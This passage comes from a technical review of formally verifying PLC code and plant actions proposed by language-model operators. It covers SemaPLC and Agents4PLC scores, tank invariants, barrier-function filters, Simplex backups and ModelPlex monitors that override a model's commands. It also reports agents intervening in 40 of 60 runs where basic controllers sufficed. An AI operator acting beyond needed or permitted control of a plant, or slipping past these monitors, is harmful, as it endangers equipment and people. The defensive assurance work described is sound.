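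k-induction cannot prove some true properties, however large k is. Suppose two counters count the same pulses, and each switches on its output at 24. In practice the outputs always agree, but the inductive step can start with one counter at 23 and the other at 22. Any number of scans can then pass without a pulse before the next pulse makes the outputs differ. The proof needs the additional invariant that the two counts are equal.

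PLCverif with the model checker NuSMV, however, proved such properties for all the safe signal chains and counters in these tests, taking at most 16 seconds. NuSMV computes which states the program can reach, and states with unequal counts are not among them. ESBMC-PLC did find the bug in every faulty version, including a bug that takes 47 scans to appear.

Engineers can also supply the missing facts. Dantas and colleagues proved exact deadlines for single timers with delays of up to 20 seconds by adding a fact that relates the timer's elapsed time to the deadline. Each proof took less than 0.2 seconds. Without such facts, bounded model checking ran out of time after nine scans when the scan length could vary. The tool checks each added fact before using it and reports a violation if the fact is false, so a false fact never leads to a false proof. A language model could therefore suggest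 these facts without anyone having to trust the model.

### Systems that generate and check code

The first systems to combine language models with PLC verification date from 2024. In *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), a language model plans a program, writes it in Structured Text and corrects it using compiler error messages. The system then checks the program with the model checker nuXmv and returns any violation to the language model.

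The weakness of this design is that a language model also wrote the formal model that nuXmv checked. If the formal model differed from the code, the proof did not apply to the code. The headline success rate, which rose from 47% to 72%, measures how many programs compiled, not how many satisfied a property.

*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) checks the code itself. Several agents look up reference material, then plan, write and debug the code. PLCverif translates the finished code for the model checker, and if the checker finds a violation, the code goes back for repair. With GPT-4o, all 23 test programs compiled, but only 8 of the 16 easy ones and 2 of the 7 medium ones passed verification.

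In one example, a light must be on exactly when button 1 is pressed and button 2 is not. PLCverif proved that the light is on in that situation, but a program that never switches the light off would also satisfy this property.

#### SemaPLC

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, present a newer system from the appliance manufacturer Midea and the robot maker KUKA. It was designed for code that has to fit into an existing project, and it works in a loop:

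1. The language model reads the project's variable names, block interfaces and conventions, and writes the requested code.
2. It reviews the code against a checklist written by engineers. A compiler then builds the code, and a test program runs it with chosen inputs.
3. Fixed code compares each result that the model reports with the log of what the tools actually did. A claim with no support in the log counts as unchecked.
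4. If every required check has passed, the system delivers the code.
5. Otherwise, the model repairs the code, with at most two attempts for each check.
6. Any edit cancels all earlier verdicts, and the checks start again.

The last rule keeps anyone from relying on an outdated verdict. A verdict applies only to the version that the tools checked, and a small change to one output can break a seemingly unrelated property. Cancelling all verdicts after an edit means that nobody has to rely on the language model to predict what the edit will affect. The system also compares a digital fingerprint of the delivered file with that of the last version that compiled.

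In one test, the code had to set a valve controller to 500 when the flow was low and to 2500 when the flow transmitter failed. If both happened, the failure took priority. The program from Agents4PLC compiled, but a later line overwrote the value for a failed transmitter whenever the flow also read low. SemaPLC's first attempt used 2500 in both cases. SemaPLC's own test found the mistake, the model corrected it, and the system ran the checks again.

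Rechecking all of a large program can be slow. Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar (2025) offer an alternative for edits that are only meant to add something. In *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach*, they translate the old and new versions of a sequential function chart into formal models, then check that every computation in the old version has an equivalent in the new one. A successful check proves that the upgrade preserves the old behaviour, including any mistakes, but does not show that the new features work.

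#### What the scores mean

Tu and colleagues compared SemaPLC with three earlier systems, using seven language models. In the first set of tests, each system wrote 117 self-contained programs, and PLCverif checked them against 607 properties, some of which the researchers had first corrected. In the second, each system wrote 65 sections of larger plant projects. The behaviour score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the program's outputs match those of a reference program in up to six scenarios.

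| System | Verified-pass rate, 117 programs | Behaviour score, 65 project sections |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 52.2 |

These are averages over the seven models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of them, SemaPLC had a verified-pass rate of 82.1% and a behaviour score of 65.4. It led the next best system by only about two or three points, so much of its average advantage comes from improving the results of weaker models.

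A program can receive a "verified pass" without satisfying all its properties, because the threshold is only 80%. The benchmark has about five properties per program, and a program with five can violate one and still pass. For the tank, the violated property could be the rule that keeps the heater off when the level is low. The threshold may be reasonable for comparing code generators, but plant operators should not load a program that violates any of its safety properties.

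SemaPLC's own loop also contains no formal verification. Tu and colleagues use PLCverif only afterwards, as an independent check, so the loop delivers code that has passed only a review and some tests. This is partly why SemaPLC is faster, taking about 71 seconds per self-contained program compared with 454 for Agents4PLC, which runs the model checker inside its loop. Six extra minutes matter little for code that may run for years, so it would make sense to add the model checker to SemaPLC's loop as a final check and require every safety property to pass.

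In a more detailed analysis of the behaviour score with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 54.1% of the outputs were correct, 18.2% were missing, 3.3% came from programs that did not build or run, and 24.4% had wrong values. Most of the wrong values appeared in scenarios where an input went beyond its normal limits. Tu and colleagues also report that KUKA's engineers spent 45% less time on PLC development with such tools, although this figure comes from internal project reports.

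#### Timers

In a separate analysis of 1,293 programs written with SemaPLC, PLCverif gave no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs that contained an on-delay timer, which switches on its output once its input has been on for a set time. Many interlocks need such a timer, for example to keep a heater off until a pump has run for five seconds.

Most of these checks failed because the tools could not translate the program or did not support the form of the property, so the model checker never tested the property itself. In principle, model checking can handle timers. A five-second timer in a PLC with a 10-millisecond scan is a counter with about 500 steps, so it has finitely many states. Dantas and colleagues ran PLCverif on ten other timer programs, after converting them to Siemens' language and using the timers in PLCverif's own library. It proved all eight safe programs correct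 and found the faults in the other two, in at most two seconds each.

Larger timer programs may still take too long to verify. In their earlier paper on ESBMC-PLC+, Dantas and colleagues report that nuXmv, one of PLCverif's model checkers, did not finish checking some timer programs within two minutes. How engineers represent time greatly affects how long verification takes. The CERN and GSI engineers assumed every scan lasts exactly 100 milliseconds, which keeps the number of states down.

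Tu and colleagues count inconclusive results as failures, so some correct programs miss the 80% threshold. Some faulty programs still reach it. The verified-pass rate can therefore be higher or lower than the share of correct programs.

### The trusted base of a code proof

A "safe" verdict on the tank's interlock protects the real heating element only if everything between the verdict and the element works. The translator is an obvious risk. Dantas and colleagues list 17 defects, or groups of defects, found in earlier versions of ESBMC-PLC, and six of these could have made the tool prove a false property. In one case it skipped a timer and reported success. They have fixed each of the six or made the tool reject the affected programs. No single method found most of the defects, which is a good reason to check a verifier in several ways.

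The model checker can also be wrong. Dantas and colleagues also tried a verifier called 2LS, which reported ten programs as safe although ESBMC found violations in them. The best protection is a second tool that shares as little code as possible with the first. Safety standards also require evidence about any tool that a safety function depends on.

The program that runs may differ from the one that the engineers verified. For example, the compiler could reorder two rungs, or the controller could store numbers in a different size. ESBMC-PLC uses MATIEC as its reference, so an error in both would go unnoticed, and Dantas and colleagues have not yet compared ESBMC-PLC with a commercial controller. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) addresses this problem for PLCs built on open hardware.

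Timer proofs also assume that scans run on schedule. Dantas and colleagues proved that a program with a 10-millisecond scan and a timer set to 50 milliseconds would respond within 50 milliseconds. When they ran the compiled timer code with one 40-millisecond scan, the response took 80 milliseconds. A controller that occasionally falls behind can therefore miss a proved deadline even if the program and the proof contain no errors.

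The language model that wrote the code is not part of the trusted base if fixed software translates the code into a formal model and engineers write the properties. The language model becomes part of the trusted base if it also writes the formal model, as in LLM4PLC, or the properties, which Agents4PLC allows when the user supplies none. When it writes the properties, one misreading can affect both the program and the property, as happened in *PLCWorld*.

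Even a perfect proof of the code covers only the controller's outputs. It can show that the PLC sends "off" whenever the temperature reading reaches 85 °C. Whether the water then stays below 90 °C depends on the sensor's error, the heater's delay and the heat already stored in the element, none of which appear in the code.

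## Setpoint changes and recovery from faults

Suppose the language-model operator proposes raising the tank's target temperature from 70 to 85 °C. Even if the new target is within its permitted range, a proof that the water never exceeds 90 °C must cover everything the plant model allows after the change.

### A safe region for the temperature

A state lists all the quantities that the plant model needs to work out what can happen next. For heating, these are the water's temperature, whether the heater is on, and how much heat its element still holds. A set C of states is *forward invariant* if no run can leave it, which *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) expresses as

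x(0) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all later times t.

An *invariant safe region* is a forward invariant set in which every state meets the requirement. A plant that starts in such a region meets the requirement for as long as it runs.

For the tank, let the gate send "off" whenever the temperature reading is 83 °C or more, and otherwise pass on whatever the language model proposes. The worst case begins with a reading just under 83 °C from a sensor that reads 1 °C too low:

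| Moment | Water is at most |
|---|---|
| The gate allows "on" | 84 °C |
| Next check, one minute later: the gate sends "off" | 86 °C |
| The heater switches off, 30 seconds later | 87 °C |
| The element has released its stored heat | 90 °C |

The threshold is therefore 83 °C, which is 90 °C minus 1 °C for the sensor, 3 °C for the two delays and 3 °C for stored heat. At a threshold of 85 °C, the water could reach almost 92 °C. If the PLC made the comparison itself in every scan, the one-minute wait would disappear, and a threshold just under 85 °C would be low enough.

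The proof needs an invariant, because the table covers only one bad case. It also needs an assumption missing from the tank's list of bounds, that a heating element warms the water no faster while cooling down than while switched on. Finally, it assumes that nothing else heats the water.

*At every check, either the heater is on and the water is at most 86 °C, or the heater is off and the water's temperature plus the rise still to come from stored heat is at most 90 °C.*

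It holds at the start if the water is cool and the heater is off. Now take any check at which it holds.

If the reading is below 83 °C, the water is below 84 °C and stays below 86 °C until the next check. If the heater is on at that check, the first half of the invariant holds. If the heater switched off during the minute, it did so within 30 seconds, while the water was below 85 °C, and stored heat cannot raise the water to 88 °C. If the heater was off throughout, heat has only moved from the element to the water, so the second half holds as before.

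If the reading is 83 °C or more, the gate sends "off". A heater that was on stops with the water at 87 °C or less, and stored heat adds at most 3 °C. A heater that was already off stays off. The invariant holds again at the next check, and the water has not passed 90 °C in between. ∎

The model can now propose any target temperature. If it proposes 85 °C, the gate cuts the heater off at 83 °C, so the water may never settle at the target.

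### Barrier functions

A barrier function h gives the safety margin at each state x as a single number, and the safe region C is the set where h(x) ≥ 0. For the tank, let W be the highest temperature the water can still reach if the gate sends "off" at every check from the next one on, and let h = 90 − W. Just after the gate allows "on" with the water at 80 °C, W is 80 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 86, so h is 4. While the heater runs, the water warms by at most 2 °C a minute, but the possible heating before the next check shrinks at the same rate, so W doesn't rise. W can rise only when the gate allows another "on", and the 83 °C rule keeps it at or below 90.

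Continuously adjustable equipment needs a condition on rates. If f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under command u, then h is a *control barrier function* when every state in C has a command u with

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate of change of h. The function α is increasing and zero at zero, so h may fall while it is positive but not once it reaches zero. With α(h) = a·h, the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at), which never becomes negative. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the central result of the theory is that if such an h exists, some choice of commands keeps the system safe. If disturbances act on the plant, the inequality must hold for the worst of them.

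Suppose the tank's heater could run at any power p from 0 to 1, warming the water by up to 2p °C a minute, with an exact sensor and no delay. With h = 87 − T, which leaves 3 °C for stored heat, and a = 0.2 per minute, the condition becomes p ≤ 0.1 × (87 − T). The heater can then run at full power up to 77 °C, at no more than half power at 82 °C and not at all at 87 °C. If the language model proposes 80% at 82 °C, the filter sends 50%, the nearest permitted value. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, treats this kind of filter as the main mechanism for overriding or adjusting a language model's commands.

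Finding h is the hard part. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) build it from a safe region that engineers have already computed. A single setting determines how early the filter intervenes. They prove that the filter keeps the system within its constraints when disturbances stay within known bounds. A neural network can approximate the calculation to make it faster, but the guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

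### Computing where the plant can go

Reachability analysis replaces the guess with a calculation. The *reachable set* from starting states X₀ within time T is

R = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, 0 ≤ t ≤ T, under any permitted disturbance }.

If R contains no state that violates a requirement, the requirement holds until time T. Tools can rarely compute R exactly, so they compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If this larger set contains no violating state, neither does R, but if it does contain one, the result is inconclusive because that state may lie outside R.

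One common method encloses the solutions of an equation in a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial with an error band around it. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through the equation x′ = x², where x grows faster as it gets larger, as in a runaway reaction. The starting value z lies between 1 and 1.25, and the time step is one eighth of a unit. The proposed polynomial is z + z²t, with a guessed error of at most 0.125 either way. The tool feeds everything within that band through the equation and gets results that differ from the polynomial by between −0.047 and 0.082. Since these differences lie inside the guessed band, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the band contains every true solution. For z = 1.25, the true value reaches about 1.48 and the polynomial gives 1.45. The tool then starts the next time step from the new, slightly wider set.

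The programs that do this are large and use rounded arithmetic, so they belong to the trusted base. Qian and Platzer remove them from it by verifying their results with a small checker written for the proof assistant Lean. They found bugs in two existing tools that could produce false guarantees. Their checker can also certify safety properties from ARCH, a competition for such tools.

The calculation can also run backwards from the violations. Let g(x) be positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, use the standard definition of the value function:

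V(τ, x) = sup over control, inf over disturbance, of the minimum of g along the run during time τ.

The control is chosen to keep that minimum high, and the disturbance is chosen to lower it. The states with V ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*, from which the worst disturbance can force a violation whatever the controller does. For the tank, g is 90 minus the temperature. The best available control is to send "off" from the next check onwards, so for a long enough τ, V equals the barrier function h defined above.

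### Handing over to a verified controller

Sending "off" is enough for the tank, but a reactor that produces its own heat needs active cooling. The Simplex arrangement, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, allows for this by including a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its parts: an unverified primary controller, the backup controller, a monitor that watches for approaching violations, and a switch. In the aircraft collision-avoidance system Auto GCAS, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

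The proof is short. Let C be a set of states from which the backup provably keeps the plant safe. At each check, the monitor lets the primary controller continue only if every state the plant could reach before the next check is safe and also lies in C. Otherwise the backup takes over, and it does so from a state in C. The plant is therefore safe at all times. ∎

Like the tank's first proof, this argument doesn't depend on how the language model chooses its commands, because the monitor checks what the plant could do under any of them. The drawback is that the backup may intervene when the model was about to issue a sensible command, because the monitor has no information about which command will come next.

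In the classic Simplex architecture, the backup controller must be verified. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. Their proof that the arrangement is safe doesn't depend on how either controller works. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, although some of their commands were unsafe.

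*GURU* applies the pattern to learned agents that sit above validated solvers, with a rules engine that selects between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems with learned parts that are too complex to verify completely. Someone still has to find C, which is most of the work for a chemical plant.

### Monitors derived from a proof

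Every proof so far depends on the plant behaving as its model allows. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives a check of that from the proof itself. It starts from a proved statement of the form

A → [α*] S,

which means that if A holds at the start, S holds after any number of rounds of α. One round consists of a control decision followed by a stretch of physics. ModelPlex turns α into a formula that compares the values before and after a round. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, the formula is true exactly when the model allows that step.

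For the tank, one round lasts a minute, and the formula would include these conditions:

- If the reading is 83 °C or more, the command is "off".
- The next temperature reading is at most 4 °C higher.
- The level falls by at most 5 percentage points.

The second limit is 4 °C because the water can warm by 2 °C while the sensor's error swings from 1 °C too low to 1 °C too high. Like Simplex, the monitor requires no information about the language model, since it checks only commands and measurements.

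The consequences of an alarm depend on which condition failed. The monitor can replace a wrong command before it reaches the heater, and the proof still holds. If the temperature jumps by 6 °C, the tank is no longer behaving as its model predicts. The monitor can still send "off", but the proof no longer guarantees that this is enough.

The derived formulas use exact real numbers, but computers round their results. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that turns a verified model and its monitors into executable code and proves that the translation preserves safety. Such a proof would catch errors like the wrapped subtraction in the tank's drain gate.

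### Where the calculation stops

The direct way to compute a value function is to store it on a grid of states, which has Mⁿ points if each of n variables has M points. For M = 101, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives 10,201 points for two variables, more than 100 million for four and more than a trillion for six, which would take several terabytes to store. A grid for the tank's temperature and level would be easy to store. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables. Faster computers have raised this limit little because each extra variable multiplies the work by about a hundred. Chen and Tomlin also show how to solve a larger system exactly if it splits into parts that do not influence each other. Chemical plants rarely split this way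 because pipes carry material and heat between vessels, often in both directions.

Taylor models avoid the grid. A polynomial of degree four has up to 1,820 terms in 12 variables and 148,995 in 41, which is large but not astronomical. However, the error bands tend to widen with every step until they cover unsafe states that the plant could never reach. According to *PIRK* (2020), the nonlinear problems in the 2018 ARCH competition had between 2 and 12 variables.

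Linear systems are far easier to verify because the effects of the starting state and of each disturbance add up, so a tool can compute them separately. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) reports complete verification of linear benchmarks with up to 1,000 variables in under a minute each. A plant may be close enough to linear near its normal operating point for these methods to help with small setpoint changes. Operators need verification most after a serious fault, but such a fault moves the plant away from that point and makes these methods less useful.

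The acetone plant in OperAItor, the simulated benchmark by Vyas and Mercangöz, has 113 variables. At each moment, 72 of them are determined by the other 41, which evolve over time. A grid with 101 points for each of those 41 variables would have about 10⁸² points, and even a grid with two points for each would have 2.2 trillion. The reaction rate also depends exponentially on temperature, and the equations change whenever a pump fails or an interlock activates.

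Neural networks can approximate value functions for larger systems. Givens and colleagues tested their network on systems with 3 to 13 variables, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on problems with up to 80. An approximation is dangerous if it rates an unsafe state as safe. Givens and colleagues therefore train their network to underestimate the true value rather than overestimate it, and in their tests it misclassified fewer unsafe states than two earlier methods.

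They also prove that if the network violates the underlying equation by at most δ anywhere, raising the safety threshold from 0 to δT makes its answer reliable. But they can check the violation only at a finite number of sampled states, so the assurance is statistical.

The tank is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines continuous change with discrete switching. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it ever reaches a given state, even when the continuous part is very simple. The reason is similar to the one behind Ray's result about rules with two counters, except that tank levels serve as the counters. A level can store a whole number n as 2⁻ⁿ, so halving the level adds one to n. The construction needs infinitely precise levels, and it doesn't prevent proofs about particular plants. But some proof attempts will never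 end, and nobody can build a tool that settles every case.

### Five checks on a simulated chemical plant

If researchers have not computed a safe region, they simulate each proposed action instead. Vyas and Mercangöz compared simulation with other kinds of check in 20 fault scenarios. Half had a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling, and the rest had two or three. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20.

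The language model could change setpoints and production rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations. In one configuration, the first well-formed proposal took effect. In another, a second call to the same language model judged the proposal. A third simulated the plant 30 minutes ahead, with and without the proposed action. A fourth used fixed rules to check whether the proposal cited valid evidence, addressed the hazard, followed procedure and stayed within the limits of authority. The last combined those rules with a 30-minute simulation.

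The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop when new alarms or pump failures triggered the decisions:

| Model | No check | Language-model judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

For the first three models, checked proposals reduced the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. But unchecked proposals reduced them to 7, so most of the benefit came from an agent reacting at all, typically by starting a standby pump.

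The checks made a large difference only for Llama, the smallest model, and the reason is unclear. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without the checks, but with the fixed rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Because blocking bad actions cannot make a model act, the improvement may have come from the detailed form that the rules made the model fill in, or from the feedback after a rejection.

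Checking mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as it detected a fault. The plant then stopped in 9 scenarios without a check, 11 with the judge, 5 with simulation, 5 with the fixed rules and 6 with both. In one unchecked run, the model lowered the target level of a leaking drum. The controller drew off more liquid in response, and the plant stopped 23 minutes into the run instead of 46. The simulation check selected a different change, which kept liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

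None of these results is a proof about the plant. The fixed rules always give the same verdict on the same record, and someone could prove properties of their code, but Vyas and Mercangöz report no such proof. The simulations used the same equations as the plant and started from its exact state, so the tests don't show how errors in either would affect the results. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

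The plant's clock was also stopped while the agents worked, which hid a serious delay. When the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column failed, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes later if nobody acted. Mistral with the simulation check took an average of 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) per decision, not counting the time needed to detect the fault, so on a running plant a correct answer would have arrived after the stop.

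In four scenarios, the column's condenser lost most of its cooling. For each one, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated every action on a list of permitted actions, including standby pumps, lower production, emergency cooling and two temperature changes. No single action kept the plant within its limits, so the right response was to call a person. Supervisor synthesis gave a stronger result for the tank with a leaking inlet, proving that no control program could succeed. In the condenser scenarios, a sequence of actions, or an action missing from the list, might still keep the plant within its limits.

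### Why single-action checks miss slow trouble

The fixed rules in OperAItor come from ADMITBench, the evaluation method by Misra and colleagues. The last of ADMITBench's five gates checks an action's physical consequences. The plant profile sets how far ahead this gate checks, so an adviser can't keep a delayed effect out of the check by choosing a shorter forecast.

Misra and colleagues state that ADMITBench does not inherit the formal guarantees of a Simplex system, and they report no results for any language model. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz used a program built to make improper proposals, and the gates blocked it in 12 of 20 cases.

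In OperAItor, the last gate measures the margin to a limit on a scale from 1 at normal operation to 0 at the limit. It rejects an action if the forecast crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 lower than with no action. For the tank, with a normal temperature of 70 °C and a limit of 90 °C, the margin is (90 − T)/20. Raising the target by 4 °C lowers the margin by exactly 0.2, so it passes this gate. Once the water has settled at 74 °C, the gate compares the next proposal with staying at 74 °C, so another 4 °C increase passes. After four such steps the water is at 86 °C, the most that the tank's invariant allows at a check with the heater on. Because each comparison starts from the state left by the last action, a series of small losses can use up the margin.

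Alhazmi used longer forecasts, running two six-hour simulations of each proposed setpoint or control-loop change, one with it and one without. The check vetoed an action for any of these reasons:

- It led to a trip that would not otherwise occur within six hours.
- It brought a trip forward by more than six minutes.
- It left the reactor less than 25 kPa below its pressure limit, and at least 1 kPa closer to it than doing nothing.
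- It left the reactor less than 3 °C below its temperature limit, and at least 1 °C closer to it than doing nothing.

Neither of these margins covers vessel levels, and the stripper level caused all three trips in the language-model runs. Alhazmi proved nothing about the check and gave no stability guarantee for the plant.

There is also little evidence that the check helped. For Claude Sonnet 5 at its higher reasoning setting, the simulation rejected none of 468 decisions. Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs without the check, and again none ended in a trip. Conventional advanced control and a simple table of alarm responses also completed all 39 runs without a trip, and conventional advanced control produced about 12% more than the language model. Across all the models tested, the agents intervened in 40 of 60 runs where the basic controllers alone would have been enough.

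Alhazmi therefore proposes a gate that forbids any action if the plant is forecast to stay within limits without that action. In a pilot on four scenarios, a cautious version of this gate reduced the share of time the system ran without handing over to a person from 100% to 41%. A plant that adopted this version would need operators ready to take over for more than half of the time in such situations.

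Simulation checks have also been used to protect real equipment. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, let language models tune the controllers of a laboratory machine that winds a continuous sheet over rollers. In simulation, each change first had to stay within the motors' limits, improve on the current settings and remain accurate when the model's physical parameters varied within a set range. The last condition addresses a weakness of the OperAItor experiments, which assumed a perfect model. The condition formally covers every combination of parameters in the range, but simulations can test only some of them. The tuned machine tracked its targets better than a standard predictive controller, which is evidence of good tuning but not of safety.

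### A proof for one vessel

A full safe region may be out of reach while a useful part of it is easy to prove. In the OperAItor plant, vapour from the distillation column condenses into a drum. Some of the liquid returns to the column and the rest leaves as product. Whatever the chemistry, the drum's contents change at the rate

condensate in − liquid returned − product − leaks.

The plant stops if the drum's contents fall to 10.59 kmol (kilomoles, a measure of the amount of liquid). In normal operation, 153.2 kmol leaves the drum each hour, or just under 2.6 a minute. If a gate shuts both outlets within one minute of the contents falling to 13.2 kmol, the drum still holds at least 10.6 kmol when they close, even if no condensate arrives. This proof assumes an exact reading, outflows no higher than normal and no leak, and it uses only one of the 113 variables.

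The proof has limits. Closing the outlets doesn't stop the benchmark's drum leak, which removes 100 kmol an hour. Shutting off the returned liquid also starves the column, as happened in the pump failure that stopped the plant in 6.9 minutes. The plant could therefore stop even if the gate protected the drum. To show that both are protected, a proof would have to cover the drum and the column together, including the heat that drives vapour from one to the other.

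## Whether the requirements and the plant model are right

The proofs for the tank assume that its two requirements and its table of bounds are correct. If any of these is wrong, the tank can still be damaged even when every step of a proof is valid.

### How a proved tank can fail

A *wrong property* is a formula that does not express what the engineers meant. One example comes from the misread drawing, which put the top of the heating element at 30% of the tank instead of 35%. A formula can also apply the right number to the wrong quantity. "The temperature never exceeds 90 °C" is a requirement on the water, but a verifier of PLC code has only the sensor reading, and the water can be at 91 °C when the reading is 90 °C.

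A *missing property* is a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, neither of the tank's requirements limits how often the heater switches. A language-model operator could alternate "on" and "off" every minute, or 720 cycles a day. A switch that lasts 100,000 cycles would then fail in under five months, and its contacts may weld together. If they do, the heater stays on even when the gate sends "off", which breaks an assumption behind the proved properties.

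With a *wrong plant model*, the requirements are right but the equipment does not behave as the proof assumes. Suppose limescale builds up on the heating element. The scale insulates the metal, so the element runs hotter and holds more heat when the power goes off, which warms the water by up to 8 °C instead of 3 °C. The gate still cuts the heater off at a reading of 83 °C, and the worst-case water temperature when the heater stops is still 87 °C. The water then climbs to 95 °C, even though the program did what the engineers proved it would do. With 8 °C of stored heat, the threshold would have to be 78 °C.

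### From prose to logic

Most plant requirements start as sentences, and English leaves open questions that a formula has to settle. Take "When the level is low, the heater shall be off". "When" could mean "at every moment while" or "at the moment that". If Y p means that p held in the previous scan, the two readings are:

- G (low → ¬on): the heater is off in every scan with a low level.
- G ((low ∧ ¬Y low) → ¬on): the heater is off in the scan in which the level becomes low.

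A program that switches the heater off when the level drops and back on one scan later violates the first formula but satisfies the second. A verifier will accept either formula, so whoever translates the sentence has to pick the right one.

Requirement patterns settle such questions in advance, because the engineer only chooses a type of rule and fills in the blanks. PLCverif's standard sentences work this way, and Dantas and colleagues provide five patterns in ESBMC-PLC. For the tank, they could be used like this:

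| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | The inlet and the drain are never open together |
| Invariant | The stored level is always between 0 and 100% |
| Absence | The heater never comes on with the level below 37.5% |
| Response | A stop request always leads to the heater being off |
| Reachability | The heater can come on in at least one run |

The reachability rule excludes programs that never turn on the heater.

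Structured English allows more variety. FRET, a requirements tool from NASA that works with PLCverif, accepts sentences in a restricted grammar and translates them into past-time temporal logic, whose operators refer only to the current scan and earlier ones. Dantas and colleagues give the example of a valve that must not stay open for more than N consecutive scans. For N = 3, the formula is

G ¬(open ∧ Y open ∧ Y Y open ∧ Y Y Y open).

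Rules about the past are convenient because a few extra variables can store the history they need. Here, a counter of consecutive open scans turns the rule into an ordinary invariant, "the count is at most 3". The translator is a fixed program, so it always turns the same sentence into the same formula. An engineer can still write the wrong sentence, but a colleague who has never studied logic has a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

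A language model can translate ordinary English into formulas, so engineers do not have to use the restricted grammar. However, the formula may not match the sentence, so someone has to measure how often it does.

### Laboratory rules compiled into monitors

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, made such measurements for chemistry laboratories. Their system turns written safety rules into monitors that check a robot's actions. A small language model, trained for the purpose, fills in a form with six fields for each rule. One rule about hydrochloric acid reads "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations", and its form contains:

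- the type of constraint: chemical incompatibility
- the substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- the actions that trigger the check: pour, transfer and mix
- the condition: the destination container does not already hold an incompatible substance
- the severity: high
- the response: block the action

Fixed code looks up the substances in a register, selects a check from a library and rejects any form it cannot compile. Once running, the monitor does not use the language model.

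The data consist of 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements, reference works and experts, expanded to 812 examples with paraphrases. The system identified the triggering actions fairly well on rules from a source it had not seen in training, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous actions. But it reproduced the condition exactly in only 23.1% of cases. It scored 36.7 on a more lenient measure that credits partial matches, though Yang and colleagues note that this measure can miss equivalent conditions such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp".

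In simulated laboratory work, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8% with the full system's monitors and 39.5% with monitors from an untrained version of the translator. Both set-ups had monitors, so the difference shows only the value of better translation.

In another test, monitors missed more unsafe scenarios because the library lacked a suitable check than because of mistranslation. Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. Monitors compiled from the human annotators' forms caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios, and monitors compiled from the language model's forms caught 41, so mistranslation accounts for 13 misses. The monitors compiled from the human forms also missed the other 16, because the library had no check for them, such as one that tracks the heat a reaction gives off.

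Plant rules change slowly, so an engineer could read every form before its monitor goes into service. That would remove many of the translation errors but would not add the missing types of check. The experiments were also all run in simulation, with one learned controller for the robot.

### Defects in a benchmark's own checks

People also write wrong properties. Before Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC on the Agents4PLC benchmark, PLC engineers audited the benchmark's 117 tasks in three rounds and found defects in the checks of 43 of them, or 37%. After further review, the researchers had revised 53 tasks. The table translates the kinds of defect they corrected into examples for the tank:

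| Defect | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | "Off below 30%" instead of 37.5% | Accepts some faulty programs |
| Contradiction | "Always on below 60 °C" and "always off below 37.5%" | Rejects every program |
| Tautology | "The heater is on or off" | Accepts every program |
| Unsupported threshold | "Off above 75 °C", which nobody asked for | Rejects some correct programs |
| Duplicate | The same rule twice | Counts one mistake twice |

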